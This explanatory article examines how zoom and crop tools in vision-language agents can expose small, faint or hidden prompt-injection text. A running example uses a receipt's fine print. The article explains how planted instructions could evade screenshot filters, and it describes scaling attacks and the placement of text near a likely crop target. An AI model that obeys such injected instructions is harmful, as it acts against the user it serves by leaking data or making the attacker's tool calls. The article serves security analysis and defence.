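# Prompt injection through small, faint and hidden text in vision-language agents that can zoom and crop

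## How vision-language agents see images, and what prompt injection is

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-VL models. Their output can include answers for a person to read and tool calls, which are structured requests that another program carries out, such as a click at a given point on a screen. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it calls a tool, sees the result and acts again until the task is done.

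The images in that loop are usually shrunk before they reach the model, so small text on a screen or in a photograph can be too small for it to read. Many agents now have a tool that returns an enlarged view of part of the image. The tool also enlarges any small text an attacker has planted there, and the model may take that text for an instruction. Planting such text is a form of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model should treat as data.

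Suppose an agent is entering a restaurant receipt, open in a window on its screen, into an expense form. Below the total, in the small grey print where a tax number and refund policy usually appear, someone has added a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to do something else. The employee who asked for the expense entry doesn't know it is there. The sentence can have an effect only if the model can read it, which depends on how the image gets from the screen to the model.

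### From the screen to the model

Software outside the model captures the screen. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer's application takes the screenshot, sends it to the model, performs the clicks and keystrokes the model specifies, and sends back the result. The model has no direct connection to the machine, so its information about the screen comes from the images the application sends.

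Processing an image at native resolution, the pixel size of the original display or photograph, often takes too much compute. A model takes in an image as visual tokens, each covering a small square of pixels, so doubling both sides of the image quadruples the number of tokens. *ERASE* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous tokens, gives a count of about 3,000 tokens for a 2K image and about 16,000 for a 4K image. Early models limited the number of tokens by resizing every image to one small, fixed size. The original LLaVA of 2023 took images of 224 × 224 pixels, as 256 tokens, and resizing to that size removed most fine detail before the model processed the image.

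Newer models accept many sizes up to some limit. Anthropic publishes its rule, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, one visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so an image of width w and height h costs

⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉ visual tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude 4.7 and later models take at most 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side; all other Claude models take at most 1,568 of each. Anthropic's system shrinks an image that breaks either limit to the largest size that respects both, with its proportions unchanged. The token limit usually bites first. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568, but the page costs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so a model with the lower limits receives it at 924 × 1307.

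Other companies set different size limits, and some models receive images at full size. OpenAI divides images into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, which it calls patches. By default, it keeps an image for GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-5.6 models at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and it rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches. A 4K screenshot needs 8,160 patches, so it isn't shrunk. Developers can save money by choosing the "high" setting, which caps the image at 2,500 patches. Google sets its limits in tokens. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the top setting, which Google recommends for computer use.

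| Model and setting | Size at which a 3840 × 2160 screen arrives | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2100 × 1180 | at most 2,500 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | whatever fits the token budget | about 1,120 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, "ultra high" | whatever fits the token budget | about 2,240 |

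An agent may well work below these limits, so the model's name alone is a poor guide to how much screen detail the model sees. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's computer use tool rejects oversized screenshots, which Anthropic previously shrank itself, so the developer's application now has to shrink them first. Anthropic's sample code for this reduces them to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 megapixels in total, well under what its newer models accept. An application that copies this code sends a 4K screen as an image of about 1429 × 804 pixels, even to a model that could have taken 2576 × 1449.

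Open-weight models use the same scheme with different numbers. Each visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 × 32 in Qwen3-VL, so an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, according to *VTCBench* (2025). In both models, a small network compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Tokens cover more pixels in Qwen3-VL because each feature covers 16 × 16 pixels, compared with 14 × 14 in Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL3 splits a large image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, each represented by 256 tokens, and adds a thumbnail of the whole image.

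The language model then receives the block of tokens for each image together with the text of the request, and writes an answer or a tool call. When discussing zooming, it helps to distinguish the source image from the exact grid of pixels that the model's encoder consumed, as Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*. At the harshest setting in their experiments, the grid had one seventeenth as many pixels as the source image, so each side was about a quarter as long. The whole view is the complete image as the model first receives it, usually shrunk.

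Suppose a letter in the receipt's fine print is 20 pixels tall on a 4K display. When the whole screen is shrunk to 1429 × 804 pixels, the letter is about 7 pixels tall, a quarter of the height of the area covered by one of Claude's visual tokens. A single token therefore covers several letters and the blank paper between the lines.

### What happens in a zoom call

To enlarge part of an image, a model has to request a crop from a tool, which returns that region as a new image. In Anthropic's tool, the model specifies the region by giving two corner points in the screenshot's pixel coordinates. The application converts these points to the real display's coordinates, captures the region at full resolution, scales it to fit the usual screenshot dimensions and returns it as the tool result. The model then has both the full screenshot and the crop in its context. Any later click still uses the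 full screenshot's coordinates, not the crop's.

Suppose the agent requests a rectangle of 300 × 150 screenshot pixels around the foot of the page to check the total on the receipt. On the 4K display, that rectangle covers about 806 × 403 pixels. If the application scales it up to the full width of 1429 pixels, the letter that was 7 pixels tall in the whole view is about 35 pixels tall in the crop and covers more than one visual token from top to bottom. The number of tokens an object spans along one side, or tokens per side, is a convenient measure of the tool's effect. The planted sentence lies in the same rectangle as the total, so it is enlarged by the same factor.

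Anthropic says this tool is for reading text that is not legible in a screenshot, such as file names in a sidebar, tab titles, status-bar text and line numbers. Zoom was off by default in the November 2025 version, but the August 2026 toolset turns on all 17 of its actions by default, including zoom. On Anthropic's own interface, the Claude 5.5 models and later ones accept only the newer toolset, so an application that moves to one of them offers zoom unless its developer turns it off. The developer still has to write the code that produces the crop.

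The crop function for Qwen3-VL works on images in the conversation instead of on a live display. Each call contains a box, a short label for what is in it, and the number of the image to crop. The box's coordinates run from 0 to 1000 in each direction whatever the size of the image, and software converts them to pixels. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), every crop joins the original in a pool of available images, so the model can zoom in step by step by cropping earlier crops. The study's evaluations allowed up to ten tool turns per question.

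Models are not especially good at choosing the rectangle, and sometimes enlarge a part of the picture that has nothing to do with the user's question. With the tool switched on, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered about 88% of the questions in V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. *Learning Where to Look* traces roughly 74% of the remaining failures to crops of the wrong region.

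The detail a zoom can add also depends on which image the software crops. Anthropic's zoom goes back to the display, so it can return detail that was lost in the whole view. Other set-ups can't do this. SWIFT's *DeepEyes*, a guide to training a zooming model with an open-source toolkit, tells developers to pass the tool an image that has already been preprocessed for the model, because the model chose its box on that version. If preprocessing shrank the image, a crop of it contains no new detail, but it can still help. Ge and colleagues point out that zooming removes the surroundings and spreads pixels the model has already seen over more visual tokens, and that it adds pixels the model never received only when the tool can reach a sharper source.

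Google chose a more open design. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026), published in January, describes a loop in which the model makes a plan, writes and runs Python code on the image, and inspects the result. The model writes whatever code it needs to crop, rotate or annotate the image instead of calling a fixed zoom function, and the altered image goes into its context like any other. OpenAI's o3 had similar abilities in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*. According to Doshi, Gemini 3 Flash zooms without prompting when it detects fine detail, but at launch it needed an explicit request to rotate an image.

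Developers have to switch this on by enabling both code execution and the model's "thinking" mode, according to Google's *Code execution*. Google has since documented the same technique for its robotics models in *Agentic vision*, and one of the uses it suggests is adding up the items on a receipt.

Code matters for hidden text because it can do more than enlarge an image. Gemini's code runs in an environment that includes Pillow and OpenCV, two image-processing libraries that can raise contrast, sharpen edges or invert colours. Anthropic's zoom only enlarges pale grey print on white paper, while a few lines of Python could turn the print black. This is an inference from the list of libraries, since Google's own examples only show cropping, rotating, annotating and calculating. Still, it makes faint text a concern for Gemini's design in a way that it is not for a plain crop.

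### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and adversarial noise

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every document and screenshot in a single context. It learns in training to follow some of this material as instructions and to use the rest only as information, but it sometimes confuses the two. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes the aim of prompt injection as making the model carry out unauthorized instructions from a third party.

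*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by where the attacker puts the instruction. The attacker either writes it into the model's prompt (direct injection) or hides it in outside content, such as a web page, that the model later processes (indirect injection). The receipt is an example of indirect injection, and also of visual prompt injection because the instruction arrives as part of a picture. The injected text is the instruction as it appears in the image.

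*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) defines the visual form strictly. The attacker controls one image, but not the system's instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far or the user's request. The user has asked for something specific and harmless, such as a field from a form. The attack succeeds only if the agent carries out a different task chosen by the attacker, such as revealing private data or calling a tool with the attacker's arguments. Making the agent's answer worse does not count. This definition fits the receipt example well, since the injected text has to override a clear request to record the total.

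Models often don't follow instructions they read in an image. Chen and colleagues note that current models read text in images very well but may treat it as data rather than as instructions. They tested two earlier methods that write ordinary instructions into the picture, counting an attack as successful if the model leaked private data or made a malicious tool call. The success rate against commercial models never exceeded 18%. These tests sent the model one image with one request and involved no zooming. The attack requires text the model can read, but legible text is far from enough to guarantee success. A zoom tool directly affects only whether the model can read the text. Experiments with the tool switched on and off are needed to find out whether it also makes the model more likely to follow the instructions.

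Security organisations still treat the risk as established. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language models. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a scenario in which an attacker embeds a malicious prompt in an image that accompanies harmless text. It adds that such a prompt need not be visible to people, as long as the model processes it. The Japanese edition, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, includes the same point. Anthropic warns developers that instructions in images can override the developers' own. It trains Claude to resist such instructions and runs classifiers over the screenshots and other results that tools return.

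Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although the two often appear together. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its own safety rules, typically by producing content it would otherwise refuse. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by noting that a jailbreaking user supplies the malicious aim, so the image has no innocent request to override. In the receipt case, the user is the victim. The injected instruction may not look dangerous, because changing an amount or opening a link can be an ordinary action when the right person asks for it, so a model that refuses every harmful request could still follow it.

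Not everyone uses the words this way. OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and the US standards agency NIST put it under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. Willison's narrower usage is more practical for small text planted in images because it focuses on whose instructions the agent is following.

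Adversarial noise, unlike injected text, contains no readable words. The attacker changes many pixels by small amounts, computed so that the model misreads the image or produces a chosen output, and a person looking at the result may notice nothing. Images suit this method because pixel values can change in tiny steps, whereas text must consist of tokens from a fixed list. Attackers can use noise for jailbreaks or indirect prompt injections, and *DE-FIVE* (2026), which proposes a detector for such images, covers both.

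To compute the changes, the attacker normally needs a model whose internals are open to inspection, and the changes may not work on other models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two methods of this kind had a success rate of 0% against every open-weight and commercial model tried. Success again meant leaked data or a malicious tool call, and there was again no zoom step. They tentatively attribute the failure to the number of possible outputs. An image classifier with K classes has only K possible outputs, so a change in roughly the right direction may be enough. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N<sup>L</sup> possible outputs of length L, and a working tool call is an exact string among them. Injected text avoids this problem because it relies on the model's ordinary ability to read, which the attacker can assume in any model good enough to process receipts. Enlarging the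 image makes the fine print on the receipt readable to a person as well, but it does not turn noise into anything readable.

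## What a crop can and cannot make legible

In the receipt example, a letter of the fine print grew from about 7 pixels tall in the whole view to about 35 in the crop. The crop spread each letter over more visual tokens and restored detail that shrinking had destroyed. Some tools spread the letters over more tokens without restoring the detail, so which kinds of hidden text a zoom can expose depends on whether the tool does both.

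*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) sets out the theory of both parts and tests it with about 187,000 requests to 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The models had to find small objects, mostly symbols on architectural drawings and floor plans. "Safe" in the title means that looking at an image in pieces does not lower the expected number of objects found, and does not refer to safety from attackers.

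### Tokens per side and their price

The first part of the gain follows from one formula:

S = ms / t

An object spans S = ms/t visual tokens per side, where m is its size in native pixels, s is the number of pixels the model receives per native pixel along one side after all resizing, and t is the width of one token in received pixels. For an object that isn't square, m is the square root of width times height. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 74-pixel symbol on a drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels. A model with 32-pixel tokens and a limit of 2,500 tokens receives the symbol about 13 pixels wide, so S is 0.40.

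The price of seeing a whole image comes out of the same formula. At scale s, a screen of W × H native pixels arrives as sW × sH pixels, and each token covers t² of them, so the screen costs about WHs² / t² tokens. Replacing s with St / m gives

tokens ≈ (WH / m²) × S².

The token size has cancelled out, so a given S takes about the same number of tokens whatever token size a vendor uses. Doubling S quadruples the number of tokens. A budget of N tokens limits S in the whole view to m√(N / WH), so doubling the budget raises that limit by only 41%.

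A crop avoids this limit by leaving out most of the image. An agent can read any one part of a screen with little compute, but not the whole screen. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same S² form for agents that choose their own crops, provided the model's recognition ability falls fast enough as S shrinks.

### A 4K screen, worked through

Take letters 12 pixels high on a screen of 3840 × 2160 pixels. The limits in Anthropic's sample code shrink that screen by a factor of about 0.37, so the letters arrive about 4.5 pixels high, and with 28-pixel tokens S is about 0.16. (Taking the height as m overstates S a little, since most letters are narrower than they are tall.)

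Now the agent zooms in on a region of 800 × 450 native pixels. The application enlarges it about 1.79 times to the usual screenshot size, 1429 × 804. The letters are now about 21 pixels high, and S rises to about 0.77. Seeing the whole screen at that S would take (3840 × 2160 / 12²) × 0.77², or about 34,000 tokens, whereas the usual screenshot and the crop take about 1,500 each. Covering the screen with crops of this size would take a five-by-five grid, or 25 crops and about 38,000 tokens.

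| What the model receives | Height of a 12-pixel letter | S | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole view, Anthropic's sample code | 4.5 pixels | 0.16 | about 1,500 |
| Whole view, largest size for Claude 4.7 and later | 8 pixels | 0.29 | 4,784 |
| Whole view, GPT-6 Astra at its default | 12 pixels | 0.38 | 8,160 |
| Crop of 800 × 450, sample code | 21 pixels | 0.77 | about 1,500 |
| Whole screen at the same S as the crop | 21 pixels | 0.77 | about 34,000 |

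Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts the last row as a single image. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image needs 35,344 patches at full detail. GPT-5.6 can take that image only after shrinking it to 2,500 patches.

The formula is different for Gemini, which Shi and colleagues treat as fitting every image, whatever its size, to a fixed grid with about 33 tokens on a side at the default setting. A 12-pixel letter then has an S of about 0.10 when the whole 4K screen fills the grid and about 0.50 when an 800-pixel-wide crop does.

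Many applications shrink the screen further than the sample code does. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends starting at 1280 × 720 for the Claude 4.6 family, which would leave the letters 4 pixels high, and at 1080p for Opus 4.7, which would leave them 6 pixels high. In its own example, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen shrinks to roughly 5 pixels wide at 1280 × 720. The guide advises developers to turn on zoom for dense screens to help the model click small buttons, and zoom also enlarges small print.

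Shi and colleagues tested models on images with eight copies of a symbol scattered among look-alikes, and looked for the S at which each model found 90% of the symbols while at least 90% of its reports were correct. Gemini 4 needed 0.29, GPT-6.1 needed 0.57, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 0.63, GPT-5.6 needed 0.64 and Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76. In the sample code, S for the whole view is below all five values, and S for the crop is just above the highest.

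These thresholds come from symbols, not text, so they don't show that the letters go from unreadable to readable. The models had a picture of the symbol to compare with, whereas reading requires telling dozens of letter shapes apart, but a reader can often guess a blurred letter from the rest of the word. Shi and colleagues extend their theorems to transcribing text and reading form fields but tested neither, so it is hard to say whether the threshold for text would be higher or lower.

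There was no sharp cut-off for symbols either. The share found rose gradually with S, and some models did well with very few tokens. On images where S was below 0.5, GPT-5.6 found 73% of the symbols on average and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 82%. The S that models need has also been falling: Gemini 4 needs less than half as much as Gemini 3.8, with the same number of tokens per image. These results are for symbols, but they suggest that shrinking a screenshot is a poor way to keep small text from a model, and that print one model can read only in a crop may be legible to its successor in the whole view.

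### Native pixels and enlarged copies

Two crops can have the same S and differ greatly in what a model can read from them. An application could cut the same region from the shrunken screenshot instead of the display, where it measures about 298 × 168 pixels in the screenshot, and enlarge it to 1429 × 804. The letters would again be about 21 pixels high, S would again be 0.77, and the crop would again use about 1,500 tokens, but each letter would be enlarged from a blurred shape only 4.5 pixels high.

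Shrinking by a factor of 0.37 merges about seven native pixels into one. Many different patterns of seven pixels have the same average, so nothing computed from the average can recover the pattern. Enlarging only fills in values between the averages. Information theory puts the limit exactly. Let Y be the wording on the screen, X the native image, R(X) the shrunken copy and η any later processing of that copy. Then

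I(Y; η(R(X))) ≤ I(Y; R(X)),

where I(Y; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y. This is a standard result called the data-processing inequality. Shi and colleagues apply it to interpolation and to grids or marks drawn on the image the model received. None of these can restore what resizing removed. A crop from the native image escapes the limit because software computes it from X and not from R(X).

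In a controlled test, Shi and colleagues cut matching crops from native images and from copies shrunk fourfold, then gave both to eight models at the same size. All eight found more symbols in the native crops. The gain ranged from 19 percentage points for Gemma 4 to 58 for Qwen3-VL. The newest models also improved, by 39 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 38 for GPT-6.1. The researchers cut the crops themselves, so the test measured the benefit of native pixels without the models using a zoom tool.

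Enlarging a copy of the received image can still help when the pixels preserve an object's shape but the object is squeezed into too few tokens. Doubling the size of test images with symbols 8 pixels across added no information, but it raised the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found from 65% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not improve (65% before, 62% after).

Shi and colleagues also tested agents with the zoom tool on. The agents searched 14 large drawings for symbols, starting from an overview 1,600 pixels long, and the researchers varied what the tool returned. One version cropped the requested region from the overview without enlarging it, another enlarged that crop, and the third cropped the region from the original drawing at full resolution. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of symbols found with the share of reports that were correct.

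For GPT-5.6, cutting alone made no significant difference, enlarging added 0.11, and native pixels added another 0.01. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only native pixels gave a statistically clear gain, of 0.09. Symbols in those overviews typically spanned nearly a whole token (a median S of 0.93), so they kept much of their shape. Letters 4.5 pixels high have lost far more, so native pixels should matter more for them, although nobody measured that here.

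The 800-pixel crop in the worked example makes the letters 4.8 times as tall as in the whole view. A factor of 2.7 brings them back to their native 12 pixels and recovers detail. The remaining factor of 1.8 is interpolation, which spreads the same detail over more tokens. A tighter crop would only add more interpolation. A model that receives the 4K screen at native size, as GPT-6 Astra does by default, gets no new detail from any crop of it, only larger letters and less clutter around them.

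Sending all the native pixels in one image does not fully replace cropping. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 scored 0.89 on the large drawings when they were 1,600 pixels long and 0.33 when it received them at native resolution. At native resolution, it often reported about the right number of symbols but in the wrong places. The model may have trouble locating symbols rather than recognising them, which would matter less for an agent that only has to read a sentence.

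### Small and faint text

None of these experiments involved injected text, so their consequences for hidden instructions are inferences. The easiest case is text that is merely small. If its letters are sharp at native resolution, a crop from the native image makes them legible, whether they belong to the attacker's sentence or the total on the receipt.

A crop can make text legible only if the source image contains the necessary detail. Enlarging letters that are only 3 pixels tall on the display adds no detail to their shapes. Blur or compression may have destroyed the fine print in a photograph before any resizing, and Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read.

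A crop also makes text legible only in the region it covers. In the drawing tests, GPT-5.6 zoomed in an average of 11.4 times per drawing, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 an average of 2.6 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never zoomed in on 9 of the 20 small drawings, although its task was to find every copy of a symbol. An agent that needs one number from a receipt has less reason to examine the rest of it, so small text far from that number may stay unread.

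Faint text loses contrast as well as shape when an image shrinks. Suppose a pen stroke is d native pixels wide and differs from the paper in brightness by c. With simple averaging at scale s, each received pixel blends a strip 1/s native pixels wide. A stroke narrower than that strip is mixed with the paper around it and keeps a contrast of at most about c × d × s. In the worked example, a stroke one pixel wide keeps at most 37% of its contrast. A crop at native resolution restores the contrast to c.

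A plain crop can't raise the text's contrast above c, the level the attacker chose, because enlarging an image leaves its brightness levels essentially unchanged. Thick strokes lose little contrast when the image is shrunk, so a crop has little to restore. Zooming in on faint text therefore helps most when the text is also thin or small.

Gemini can write image-processing code that reduces that faintness. Stretching the contrast multiplies every brightness difference by some factor, so c becomes several times larger. By the inequality above, this adds no information, but it may turn a difference too slight for the model to use into an obvious one.

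Stretching contrast works best on a native crop, where the letters still have their shapes and their full difference c from the paper. It fails if rounding or compression has already merged the letters with the paper, and it also amplifies noise. Shi and colleagues did not vary contrast, so their results don't show how faint text can be before a model misses it.

### Covered text and text that appears on shrinking

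Text behind another window, under an opaque picture or below the visible part of a page has no pixels in the screenshot. Anthropic's zoom captures a region of the display, so it returns a more detailed image of whatever covers the text. In the notation used earlier, the image X is the same whatever the hidden words are, so I(Y; X) is zero and no processing of X can raise it.

A cover hides text completely only if it is opaque. If a little of the text shows through, it is faint text, and contrast stretching might bring it out. The agent can also uncover the text by scrolling down or closing a window. The next screenshot then contains pixels that the previous one lacked, and a zoom can enlarge them.

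Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the web page itself instead of a screenshot. Text on the page that never appears on the screen might reach the model through such a tool, whatever its size or colour. Photographs can also contain hidden text in their metadata, such as captions and camera data. According to Anthropic, Claude does not receive an image's metadata, so an instruction placed there won't reach the model unless the agent opens the file with another tool.

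The last kind of hidden text, unlike small print, can disappear when the model zooms in. In a scaling attack, the attacker arranges the pixels of a harmless-looking image so that letters appear only when software shrinks it and averages those pixels. A crop of the original image at native size or larger skips this averaging, so the letters tend to vanish. The model may therefore read an instruction in the whole view, zoom in on it and find an ordinary picture. If the tool instead crops the shrunken copy, the letters remain and are enlarged.

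A zoom call can also shrink the region it crops. With the limits in the sample code, it shrinks any region wider than about 1,429 native pixels. The scale is then between 0.37 and 1, which differs from the scale the attacker planned for. Whether the letters stay legible probably depends on how the attacker made the image.

For zoom tools, Shi and colleagues assume that a model finds at least as much in a native crop as in the same crop from a degraded copy. This held for all eight models they tested on ordinary symbols, but it fails for images built for scaling attacks. The native pixels of such an image contain all the information needed, since shrinking them again brings the letters back, but a model that views those pixels enlarged has no letters to read.

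The attack also depends on how the resizing software averages pixels. Anthropic tells developers to use whichever resizing algorithm is convenient, because the common ones gave identical results in its tests of how accurately Claude clicked. But algorithms that work equally well for clicking can weight the native pixels differently, so an image that produces letters under one may produce only noise under another.

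## How a zoom tool changes the threat model

A crop can make planted text legible, but the text does harm only if the attacker can place it in the image, the model encounters it, and the model then does something it shouldn't. Researchers describe such conditions in a threat model, which states what an attacker controls, knows and wants.

### What the attacker controls

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one image and none of the model's other input. The attacker can't look inside the model but can send the agent images and watch how it responds, which in their experiments meant up to 1,600 attempts per target. The attacker may or may not know the user's request. When the researchers moved their injected texts to different images and questions, the success rate (the share of cases in which the model made exactly the tool call they wanted) fell by about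 a third, so knowing the task helps the attacker but isn't essential. None of these tests involved a zoom tool.

Other attackers must write their text without knowing what the user will ask. The attacker in *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) builds misleading text into a phone app before its release and can't change it afterwards. This attacker knows only what people usually do in the app.

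The attacker controls the same image with or without a zoom tool, but the tool lets more of that image reach the model. Letters that are lost when the image is shrunk can now affect the model if it crops the right spot. The attacker has to guess where the model will crop, though someone with access to the same agent could probably find out by trial and error.

### Four views of one screen

People and models often receive different pixels from the same source. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats the processing that causes this difference as something an attacker can exploit. If the application also has a filter and a zoom tool, there can be up to four views of the source. The table shows how the receipt's fine print, in letters 20 pixels tall on a 4K display, appears in each view.

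| Who or what is looking | Height of a letter | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the display | 20 pixels | Faint text, and small print nobody bothers to read |
| A filter that checks the screenshot | 7 pixels, or less if it shrinks the image again | Small text |
| The model, in the whole view | 7 pixels | Small text |
| The model, after a crop | about 35 pixels | Everything outside the crop |

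A person sees more pixels than the filter receives but may still miss the injected text. Li and colleagues wrote text in a colour close to its background, and none of their 195 participants noticed it unprompted. They also placed content under a phone's camera cutout, which partly hides it from the user but not from a screenshot. Their agents used ordinary screenshots and had no zoom tool, so a model can read text that a person misses even without zooming.

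A zoom tool lets the model see images that the filter hasn't checked. The filter can pass a screenshot in which a planted sentence is a grey smudge, and the model can then zoom in and read the sentence in a crop that neither the filter nor the person saw.

### One check, many later readings

In a related problem, which security engineers call "time of check to time of use", a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then acts on the outdated result. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) applies the idea to browser agents, which choose an action from a snapshot of a page, though the page may change before they act. In desktop agents, according to *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), the check is the model's reasoning over a screenshot and the use is the mouse click.

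A zoom tool can let an agent read new text from an image that has already passed a filter, even though the image hasn't changed. Suppose the user uploads a photograph of the receipt, and a filter checks a shrunken copy and finds nothing. Five steps later, the model crops the original, and text that no filter has checked enters the conversation. Each further crop can add more. The agent in *ViRA* (2026), which is designed for very large images, crops from the original by default.

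On a live display, Anthropic's zoom tool takes a new capture of the region, so the crop can show both finer detail than the last screenshot and content that has appeared since.

The obvious remedy is to check every crop. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends passing each tool's raw output to a small classifier before the main model receives it. Developers who use Anthropic's computer use tool can do this for crops, because their own application produces them. If Anthropic's own classifiers flag a possible injection in a tool result, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Checking every crop means that an agent that zooms ten times needs eleven checks instead of one, which adds delay and cost.

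### The model chooses where to look

The model can read large injected text in the screenshot itself, but it has to zoom in on the right region to read text that only a crop can reveal. Whether it does depends partly on the user's request. According to Anthropic, Claude zooms when a user asks about small text or a particular screen element that it can't read in the screenshot. Developers who want more zooming can ask about a specific region instead of the whole screen. A request for the tax number on a receipt may therefore lead the model to zoom in and read an instruction planted there, while a request to file the receipt under "travel" may not.

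*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) measured how often models' answers described cropping or zooming, and found that the rate can vary widely by task. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on described it in 52.1% of answers to spatial questions and 1.4% of answers to academic ones. With thinking off, the spatial rate fell to 17.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 1.7% on any type of question. These models are old, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the crops had really happened or the models had made them up.

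The model decides where to crop based on what it can see in the whole view. For example, an attacker who expects the agent to look for a total can put the injected text next to it, so that one crop enlarges both.

A small experiment with text tools shows that exposure can strongly affect an attack's success. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini by planting an instruction in its first, second or a later tool result. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in one of the agent's actions. Over 20 scenarios, the success rate was 60% when the instruction was in the first result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third.

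Most of the drop from the first position to the second came from runs in which the agent finished the task before reaching the instruction. In the first position, the agent reached the instruction in 18 runs and followed it in 12 of them (67%). In the second, it reached the instruction in 7 runs and followed it in 4 (57%). The test involved no images or zooming, but users should be protected by the same kind of accident when the model never crops the fine print that contains an instruction.

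### Text in a crop is still data

A crop usually arrives as a tool result, and its text has no more authority to instruct the model than it had in the original image. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in six levels and puts both images and tool outputs at the lowest, "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority. OpenAI adds that its production models don't yet fully match the document.

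The attacker's text could work less well in a crop, which the zoom tool returns as a tool result, than in an image in the user's turn. Anthropic tells developers to put untrusted content only in tool results, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. Chen and colleagues put their images in the user's turn. They expect their attack to work less well in a tool result, but they didn't test this.

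Some zoom tools don't offer this possible advantage. *ViRA* returns the crop in the next user turn, inside markers that label it as a tool response. A model that is sceptical of tool messages may be less sceptical of user messages. A model might also take text more seriously after choosing to enlarge it, which can only be settled by experiments with the crop tool switched on and off.

### The risk as a product

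For text that the model can read only in a crop, four things have to happen in turn, so the probability of harm is a product:

P(harm through zoom) = c × r × o × a

Here c is the probability that a crop covers the text, r the probability that the model reads the text if a crop covers it, o the probability that the model obeys the text if it reads it, and a the probability that the resulting action goes through if the model obeys.

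The model may also read the text in the whole view, with no zoom at all. If that happens with probability w, the total is

P(harm) = w × o₁ × a₁ + (1 − w) × c × r × o₂ × a₂.

The first term covers cases in which the model reads the text in the whole view, including those in which it later crops the same text. The second covers cases in which the model first reads the text in a crop. Obedience and permissions have separate subscripts because they may differ between the two cases.

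The following figures are invented for illustration, with o and a the same on both paths.

| Step | Zoom off | Zoom on |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text in the whole view (w) | 5% | 5% |
| Otherwise, a crop covers it (c) | – | 40% |
| Model reads it in that crop (r) | – | 90% |
| **Model reads it at all** | **5%** | **39.2%** |
| Model obeys (o) | 10% | 10% |
| Action goes through (a) | 50% | 50% |
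| **Harm** | **0.25%** | **1.96%** |

The zoom tool raises the chance that the model reads the planted text by 34 percentage points, but raises the chance of harm by only 1.7, because 95% of readings lead to no harmful action. Both chances still rise nearly eightfold, so an attacker who plants the sentence in 100,000 receipts gets 1,960 harmful actions instead of 250. The increase in harm also depends on o being low. If the model obeyed half the time, the same change in reading would add 8.6 points. That rate is plausible, since Chen and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to make the attacker's exact tool call in 47% of cases, using text optimised against that model and no zoom.

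Zhao and colleagues measured something similar when they used scaling attacks against web agents that had no zoom tool. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from a baseline of 37.33%, and took an action that served the attacker in 4.00%, up from 2.33%. With GPT-4o, it reported the instruction in 30.33% of cases, up from 12.67%, and took such an action in 3.67%, up from 1.67%.

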